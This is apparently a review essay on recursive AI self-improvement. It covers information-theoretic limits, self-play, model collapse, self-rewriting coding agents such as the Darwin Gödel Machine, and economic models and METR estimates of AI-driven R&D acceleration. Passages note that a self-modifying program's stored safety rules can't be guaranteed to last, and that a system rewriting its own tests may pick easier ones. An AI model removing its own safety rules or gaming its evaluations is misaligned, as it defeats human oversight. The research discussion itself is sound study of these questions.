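The derivation assumes that no information enters from outside, since otherwise the first program and n would not be enough to determine the nth program. Mahoney made this part of his definition. In the 2008 message that *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) answers, he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution because they use external information. His examples of self-improvement included computers that help design faster computers, and people who engineer their descendants to have larger brains. But engineers would need experiments for either, and the results would also be external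 information.

Even a little input makes the bound irrelevant. At about 1 bit per letter, a 100-letter sentence can supply five times as much information as a million closed rewrites would add.

### Speed and skill without longer descriptions

A sealed system can also improve a great deal while its Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained itself over about 4.9 million games. Anyone with the original program could recreate the final version by running it for the same number of games, with random numbers from a fixed generator. The number of games takes only 23 bits to write down. The early and late versions therefore have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, although only the late one can play well without further training.

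Yudkowsky makes the same point with a larger example in *Complexity and Intelligence*. A short program could simulate the evolution of 10^44 organisms and print out the winner of a competition among them. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity would be no greater than the program's. A few million random changes to the winner's design would greatly increase its complexity and almost certainly ruin it. Similarly, McCabe observes that a billion personal computers are hardly more complex than one, although they can do far more work.

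A program's complexity limits its mathematical ability. No program can solve the halting problem, determining whether a given program ever stops, for all programs much longer than itself. Yudkowsky argues that this is only an upper limit, which real programs come nowhere near, so it doesn't show that a system must become more complex to solve harder problems. He would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, could solve the halting problem for all 50-state machines. He agrees that a sealed mind has some ultimate limit in mathematics, but thinks that a simulated civilisation larger than the visible universe could fit below it.

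Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for problems that a system can solve by thinking, but it doesn't help with facts that nobody has observed. A system that receives no new data can't work out how a coin landed in another room, however clever its successors are. It also can't work out how patients will respond to a drug, unless its existing data determine the answer.

Mahoney and Yampolskiy both list another argument, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of the solution, the program could solve the problem all along. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The proof works only if "can solve"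 means "will solve eventually, by any route", and that definition leaves out the difference self-improvement makes.

Denis reaches a related conclusion from how computers run programs, calling self-rewriting "only an illusion". There is no firm distinction between a program and its data, so a fixed program can imitate a self-rewriting one by storing the changing part as data. Rewriting doesn't let a computer solve any problem that was unsolvable before, but a rewritten program can run much faster than an imitation of it, which can determine whether a system with limited time finds an answer.

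### An introspection threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to propose a modern version of von Neumann's threshold. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation, and they describe a program that uses it to improve itself. Given the text x of a program, a procedure simulates x for at most T steps, a second procedure V evaluates the result, and a third procedure M modifies x accordingly. In symbols,

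f(x) = M(V(simulate x for T steps)).

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that, for any computable function f, some program computes f on its own text. We can choose f so that the program simulates and evaluates itself, then outputs a modified version that can do the same.

They prove that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. But in the proof, the program accepts every change and steps through all possible texts in order until it finds the target, which could take about 2^800 steps for a target of 100 bytes. They also prove that if V checks proofs and M searches for them, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and its rewrites have the same guarantee.

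They also prove that some systems must contain a stored description of themselves and something that reads it, much like von Neumann's tape and constructor. This holds for any finite system that works out each change itself, can write any content into any part of itself, and is not given its own code.

The threshold is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first version has this introspective structure. Zhang and colleagues add that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance. They also suggest that systems below some critical level of self-modelling will get worse or stop improving, but they don't prove this or measure such a level.

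They judge that current language models fall short for three reasons:

- **Access.** There is no established evidence that a deployed model can read or control its own weights, which are far too large for it to take in at once. Agents that rewrite the software around a model leave the model itself unchanged.
- **Depth.** A standard model does a fixed number of steps in sequence for each piece of text it produces, which is too few for an open-ended simulation of itself. Writing out its reasoning allows more steps, but these operate on text and don't simulate the weights.
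- **Self-reports.** A model that reports being uncertain may only be reproducing how people write about uncertainty.

The experiments they review on the third point conflict. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after being trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests the first model had some private access to itself. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues call the present state "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

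The point about access is weaker than it looks, because the theorem assumes that nobody gives the system its own code. At an AI company, the weights and training code are files that an agent with permission can open. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but say the system would then depend on outside support. It may then not count as autonomous in their sense, but it could still improve. They also argue that a model can represent its weights only approximately, with errors that compound. This doesn't apply to the files, which a computer can copy exactly.

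Their first theorem implies that if a program can rewrite every part of itself, a safety rule stored in its own code can't be guaranteed to last, and neither can any code that protects the rule. An unconditional guarantee needs something outside the program that it can't modify, such as separate hardware or human oversight. The theorem doesn't imply that a given system will remove its safety rules.

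### How much self-knowledge an improver needs

Yampolskiy suggests that any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system that does understand itself might lose that ability as it improves, because each version is harder to understand than the last.

Evolution has improved brains without understanding anything. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below their threshold and describe undirected change as degenerative. This fits poorly with von Neumann's account, in which selection acts on random errors on the tape. Living things carry a description of themselves complete enough for reproduction, and their lineages can become more capable even though no organism simulates itself.

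Wang (2018) formally models a self-improving system as a series of programs, each of which generates the next. The programs have to get better at generating good future programs. In Wang's simulations, the time to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2ⁿ candidates, this time grows in proportion to n, whereas the time for a blind search doubles each time n increases by one. The simulations don't show that useful real programs are as easy to find.

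A language model's training recipe can serve as its description. It plays much the same role as von Neumann's tape, because developers can copy it as data or run it as instructions to build a new model. A recipe of 125 kilobytes is short enough for a language model to read in full. The recipe leaves out the training data and the data centre, but a successor can use both without the model having to describe them. So a model that knows nothing about its own weights could still improve the recipe by trial and error, as developers do.

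Self-knowledge can greatly reduce the testing a system needs. At one test a second, trying every one-bit change to a 25-megabyte design takes over six years. If the system could trace a fault to one thousandth of the design, it could try every one-bit change there in a little over two days. Trying every pair of changes there would still take over 600 years, but that is a millionth of the time needed for the whole design.

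## Where the information for an improvement comes from

A system that can read and rewrite its own design still has to find out which changes make it better. A common objection to self-improvement is that a system working alone can't do this, because it can't learn anything new about the world by processing its own output. Mahoney's bound is a similar claim about the length of programs. The more familiar version of the objection is about data and rests on a theorem from information theory.

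### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that learning Y reveals about X. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is a set of observations that depend on X, and Z is whatever a system computes from Y, perhaps with the help of random numbers. By the data-processing inequality,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

However much processing goes into Z, it can't reveal more about X than the observations did.

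For example, suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. A model fitted to those tosses gives heads a probability of 70 percent, and it can simulate a million more tosses. A second model trained on the simulated tosses will estimate a probability very close to 70 percent. That estimate still rests on only ten real tosses, although a million appear to support it, and a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17 percent of the time.

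Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply this reasoning to language models that train on their own text. Suppose a successor R learns only to predict the output of its predecessor Q. Its average prediction error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is how unpredictable Q's output is, which R can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. The second term is never negative and reaches zero only when R equals Q. The best possible student of Q is therefore an exact copy of Q, even with unlimited data and computing power.

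The current version of the paper, which first appeared in January 2026, rejects some stronger forms of the objection, including the claim that a method that favours short programs can escape the data-processing inequality. Preferring short explanations adds no observations, although it may help a system work out sooner what its observations already imply.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether 26 language models predict like Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted vote of programs. Such a predictor can't do much worse than any method it includes. If a simple method starts with a tenth of the votes, the predictor can do worse than that method by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on any sequence. On the worst sequences of 24 digits, the best language model did worse by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. The result covers only strings of digits in one format, and a predictor that gave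 the simple method fewer votes could do worse by more than 3.32 bits. The result also matters less for self-improvement than the paper's title suggests, since evolution produced useful changes without predicting anything.

They conclude that a self-improving system needs to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test what follows from them against something it doesn't control. They accept that a neural network could do this. A language model that writes and runs a program could do it too, so the conclusion is much less of an obstacle than it first appears.

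### Chess from its rules

The usual reply to the objection is that a system can gain a great deal of skill without new observations, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A program that lists the legal moves in chess and recognises checkmate takes only a few thousand bytes. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can tell what that move is just by reading the rules.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a more general version of that program. It learns as follows:

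1. A neural network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, mostly along moves that the network rates highly, and this usually gives a better choice than the network's first guess.
3. When a game ends, the rules determine whether it was a win, a draw or a loss.
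4. Training moves the network's estimates towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards the choices made by searching. The next games use the new weights.

Each round teaches the network to guess immediately what previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games played in those four hours at about 20 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength came from good guesses about which moves to consider.

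None of this violates the data-processing inequality. Everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules, so it learned nothing about the world beyond them. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with a list containing a single mark. If the list has 1,024 places, it determines the mark's position, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has checked only half the places has, on average, 5.5 of those bits. Checking more places gives them more usable information, although the list hasn't changed.

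Kolmogorov complexity barely captures what such a learner gains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it with epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One can estimate epiplexity by training a network and adding up how far its error is above the final level at each step. Random noise scores near zero because the error can't fall, and simple repetition scores low because the error falls at once. Chess games would score much higher because the error keeps falling for a long time as the network learns their patterns.

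Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information, which is true of their measure, epiplexity, but not of mutual information with the outside world. They also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. AlphaZero shows how narrow the gain can be. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that one method mastered chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

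### Tests outside the system's control

Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who won, regardless of what the network predicted. Other verifiers are also independent of the model's predictions. A proof checker rejects an invalid step even if the model gave it a high probability, and running a program shows whether its output is right and how long it takes. With such checks, a model can improve even when it produces nearly all of its own training material.

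In Zenil and colleagues' calculation, a successor that trains only on its predecessor's attempts that pass a test is no longer copying its predecessor. If a fraction p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt becomes 1/p times as likely as before. If one attempt in eight passes, a successor that learns the filtered output perfectly passes every time. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to select, and if it succeeds once in a million attempts, each success takes a million tests on average.

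The test also has to be very reliable when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the test wrongly passes one in a hundred of the others. In a thousand attempts, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones will pass. Training on all the answers that passed would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the test accepts.

Zenil and colleagues compared loops with and without outside answers in a small experiment. A program had to identify which of 11,250 candidate rules produced a sequence, starting from eight known bits and adding one more in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, it added the bit that its current best rule predicted. In a second loop, it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit. In a third, it asked for the true value of the bit about which the leading rules disagreed most.

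| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified exactly | Average cycles needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% | 14.7 |
| True value, random position | 99% | 88% | 7.3 |
| True value, most disputed position | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

In every condition, the program's chosen rule agreed with all the bits it had accepted, so agreement alone didn't show whether it was learning. The closed loop's failure isn't surprising, since singling out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13 bits and it had only eight. A program that chose its questions needed fewer answers than one that didn't, so a cleverer system could learn more from the same number of experiments.

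A model can also judge its own work, but it may make the same mistakes in judging as it did in producing the work. In the study of 26 language models, errors that no weighted vote of the candidate programs could explain were more strongly correlated within model families (0.47) than between them (0.29). Zenil and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because they chose the test after an earlier one had found no difference.

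Much of science and engineering has no test as quick or clear as the rules of chess, and someone studying an unfamiliar process may not know what to measure. The test may also need to change as a system takes on new work. If the system rewrites the test, it may choose one that is easier to pass.

### What happened when models trained on their own text

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeated training on a model's own output can make models worse, an effect they called model collapse. In their main experiment with text, they fine-tuned a small language model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement for the whole data set. They trained the next model on that replacement and repeated this for several generations. The later models did worse on real text and produced some strange passages. When they kept a tenth of the original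 data in each generation, the decline was minor.

Part of the cause is chance. Suppose some phrase accounts for one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and the next model learns only from a sample of a thousand. There is a 37 percent chance that the phrase doesn't appear in the sample at all, and then no later generation can recover it. Zenil and colleagues derive the average loss for a simple model in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs. If V is the chance that two random outputs differ, then on average

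V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V.

With a thousand outputs per generation, the model loses 0.1% of its diversity each generation and eventually produces the same output every time.

The collapse occurs when each generation's output completely replaces the data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the real data and adding generated data to it avoids this. Other researchers stabilised the process by correcting the generated examples or editing real text instead of generating text from scratch.

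The share of real data doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum, and Zenil and colleagues also call such a requirement too strong. In their model, each generation mixes the true distribution with the previous model's. If the true share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the remaining error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. By round 99, real data make up only 1 percent of the mix, but 99 percent of the error has gone. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains. The remaining error in this model depends on the total amount of correction over all the rounds.

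Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, still list model collapse among the main obstacles to self-improvement, and cite a finding that even a tiny fraction of generated data can cause it. The later results suggest that this depends on how developers use the data. Collapse is a serious problem for a careless training loop, but it doesn't show that training must fail when developers keep old text, filter new text and compare models on real examples.

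### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems improve by changing their software, without training on their own output at all. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built as a practical relative of the original Gödel machine, with tests in place of proofs. The system is a coding agent, a language model surrounded by software that lets it run commands and edit files, and it works on its own software in a loop:

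1. An archive starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent examines the logs of its attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on one of the benchmarks the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
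5. Every new agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had checked, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the fairer measure, because choosing the best of many agents on a small test tends to favor lucky ones.

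The discovered changes were fairly ordinary. One let the agent view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a specific piece of text, whereas before it could only handle whole files. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared their full system with two controls, and it did better than both. In one control, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents never improved the modifier. This version gained at first but soon levelled off. The other control had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the full system's best agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

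The first control supports the claim that the improvement was recursive to some extent, because agents that were better at coding also produced better agents. Recursive improvement was easier for this system because its task and its method of improving itself were both coding. A system whose task was translating poetry would not have this advantage.

The changes also helped with models and benchmarks that weren't used to find them. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 percent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the original's 20 percent.

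The data-processing inequality implies that the information behind these gains had a source. The 80 new agents produced about 5,000 pass-or-fail results on SWE-bench, less than a kilobyte of information, plus whatever the agents could learn from their logs. The code for the new tools contains much more than that. Most of it must have come from the underlying language model, which had learned from people's code how editing tools work. The tests mainly showed which of the model's changes to keep.

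That model and the rules for managing the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. People had written the tasks. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Successors

Later systems change other parts of this loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well all their descendants are likely to do, because an agent's own score may be a poor predictor of its offspring's performance. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a software problem, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as the first to do this in real time. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience with one another.

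*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that proposes changes. This is closer to improving the way a system improves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This may avoid the limits of a fixed benchmark, but it gives up some of the independence that makes a test useful. Its designers try to control that loss by limiting how the evaluators change.

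Other systems change how a model is trained. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to improve a small Google model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The first trained model scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy the instructions instead of answering. The agent found the fault and changed the format of the training examples, and the model then scored 30.1 percent on the official test, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Guessing would score 25 percent because each question has four options. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the agent repaired the training than that the model became better at science.

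*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that a newer system scored 35.7 in one comparison on the same kind of task, compared with 31.9 for the best earlier system. The two systems used different versions of the language model that runs the agent, so the newer version may explain some of the difference.

### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest detailed example, the four-round run on a 30-billion-weight model mentioned earlier. The model had to solve logic puzzles in a public competition. People prepared a working set of training code and data, then left the system to run for several weeks.

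In each round, eight identical agents started from the same original code. One ran it unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance, while the others each explored a different kind of change, such as a new data mix or training schedule. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. It followed fixed instructions that it couldn't edit.

| Round | Score on the system's own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
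| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system placed eighth of about 4,000. In round 3, the agents raised the score on their internal test, mainly by training the model on equation puzzles, its weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely changed. For round 4, the planning agent switched from asking for higher internal scores to asking for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score, such as giving less weight to overrepresented kinds of puzzle.

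People had already written into the system's fixed instructions that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the system should watch the gap between the two scores. Shi and colleagues call the agent's response a discovery because it detected that its measure had become misleading. The agent applied its instructions well, but it didn't have to work out which test was more reliable. The system also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so the final score isn't fully independent of the search.

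The loop wasn't strictly recursive either, because the agents carried no memory from round to round and the improved model played no part in the next one. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, as a human team would, but unnoticed differences accumulated until the researchers couldn't tell which changes had helped. Starting afresh each round kept the results comparable, and lessons passed from one round to the next only through the search plan. They ran just one campaign, on one model and one benchmark, apart from runs on models of 120 and 550 billion weights, for which they had no human results to compare with.

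| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Who supplies the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | The network's weights | The rules, search method and training method | The rules of the game |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model and archive rules | People, through coding benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code, with a new way to choose parents | The language model | People, through coding benchmarks |
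| Live-SWE-Agent | The agent's tools, while it works | The language model | People, through software problems |
| Hyperagents and Gödel Agent | The agent's code, including the procedure for changing it | The language model | People, through task scores |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training code, data and the search plan | The original code and model, and the planner's instructions | The competition's organisers |

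### Why the gains level off

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues claim that most self-improvement loops quickly stop making progress. Their best evidence comes from models that revise their own answers. The Self-Refine method stopped improving after a few rounds, and Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. There is less evidence that loops with an outside test stop improving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't know whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds, and four rounds of A-Evolve-Training are too few to show a trend.

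Unreliable feedback is the most convincing explanation for why models fail to improve when they revise their own answers. A model that can't detect its mistake has no basis for choosing the better answer, and a model that wrongly detects one may replace a correct answer. If this is the whole explanation, a good outside test should restore progress. An outside source did restore progress in Zenil and colleagues' experiment, but it supplied true answers, which help more than a verdict of right or wrong. Some models also fail to correct an error even after someone points out where it is, so unreliable feedback can't be the only problem.

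Agents that rewrite their own software are more likely to be limited by their language model, which stays fixed. Better tools can help a model use abilities it already has, but once the tools are good enough, the model's mistakes cause most failures. The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this explanation. It did no better than the older model with the original tools, but considerably better with the improved ones. A system that could also retrain its model might get past this limit, although each attempt would cost far more.

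Zhang and colleagues put more weight on a system's limited access to itself, which underlies their introspection threshold. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training both improved without any insight into a model's weights. Self-Refine and a coding agent reached similar plateaus, which model collapse can't explain because neither system trains on its own output.

The tests may also cause some of the levelling off. A score can't exceed 100 percent, and a system close to the best human entry may have few easy gains left on that benchmark. In A-Evolve-Training, the leaderboard score rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.01 in each of the last two. These differences are too small, and the scores too noisy, to show whether the gains shrank because the system was producing fewer good ideas or because the benchmark left little room for higher scores. Testing the same system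 on a harder benchmark would help to separate these explanations, as would replacing its language model while keeping everything else the same.

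## Whether improvements compound in AI research

The agents that rewrote their own code or training methods ran for too few rounds to show whether one improvement makes the next easier to find. AI companies have been improving their models for years, increasingly with the models' help, so their records cover a much longer series of improvements. Economists interpret such records with a growth model in which better software adds to research effort but also leaves harder problems for the next round.

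### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let S be research effort. In a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed for technology in general in 1995,

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder, so Thorstad's pond that nobody restocks corresponds to a positive β.

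When people do the research, A can grow at a steady rate only if rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. That requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If it is 2, each doubling of effort eventually buys two doublings of A.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If more efficient software also needs less compute to run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research are above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

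| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years. No real system could do that, so λ − β would have to fall at some point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. It mostly studies a weaker case, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

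AI does all the research in the last row too, but progress still slows, much as Chollet predicted. Full automation therefore isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, contrary to what Good assumed.

### Estimates of the returns

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone, because it only requires comparing how fast software and research effort have grown. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that A triples every year. The staff of leading AI companies and the computing power available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year too. This puts the returns to research at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

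The estimate is rough. Other estimates of how fast A grows range from about 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training in large models, to 10 times a year for all stages together. If effort triples each year, these figures put the returns between 0.8 and 2.1. Effort may also have grown faster recently, because companies now use much more AI in research, which would lower the returns.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They don't claim that software progress can speed itself up with a fixed number of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that it can't. Any acceleration would then have to come from AI adding to the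 research effort.

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so S doesn't rise in proportion to A. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Going by past models, each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points. Let e be the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

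(λ/β) × e × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 is the number of points gained when A grows by a factor of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. With returns of 1, e has to be at least 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of e. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, which Cunningham and colleagues strongly doubt, productivity rose by only 9 percent per point. Doubling A would then raise research effort by a little under half, but with returns of 1, effort must double to keep up the pace. To reach the threshold, staff would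 have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

This calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but a different input can reverse the result. If A grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Recent values of e may also be higher than the average over 16 points, since later models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

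### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of its products. If AI supplies a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, how much research speeds up depends on how well researchers can substitute for experiments.

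Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally at first. If either can fully replace the other, research effort rises about fiftyfold. If each extra researcher adds less than the one before without more experiments, but always adds something, effort might rise tenfold. If every idea needs its own experiment, so that half the time goes to thinking and half to testing, effort can't double. The last case uses the same formula that Thorstad used for bottlenecks, with half the work stuck at its old speed.

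In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closest to the truth. They looked at how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computing power as the relative prices changed. If companies readily switch to whichever is cheaper, researchers and computing power are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments.

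If small experiments are enough, better software eases the computing bottleneck by letting the same chips run more experiments. Eth and Davidson argue this, pointing out that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. But if companies have to test each idea at close to the scale of a full training run, and those runs keep growing, the gain may disappear.

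Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that size does matter. For the first stage of training, software efficiency had grown 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an extreme case in which a model's ability depends on

min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used to train it. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the result from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

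They also offer a less pessimistic explanation of Gundlach's finding. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large sizes. Researchers who were short of chips might look for and find other algorithms. Historical data can't settle this because companies never had to stop adding chips during the period it covers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

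Most of these estimates come from public data, which are poor for models released since 2024. METR obtained much better data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of two or three full-time METR researchers from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

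METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency and computing power, so the exponential rate itself had nearly doubled. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

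METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of the different causes simply add together, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

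METR also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. If that is right, the bottleneck in experiments is not yet severe at Anthropic. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

These results depend a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

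METR's figure of 1.9 also depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

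The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, on which progress may be faster than in AI research itself. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace since then look fast. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the scores have sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

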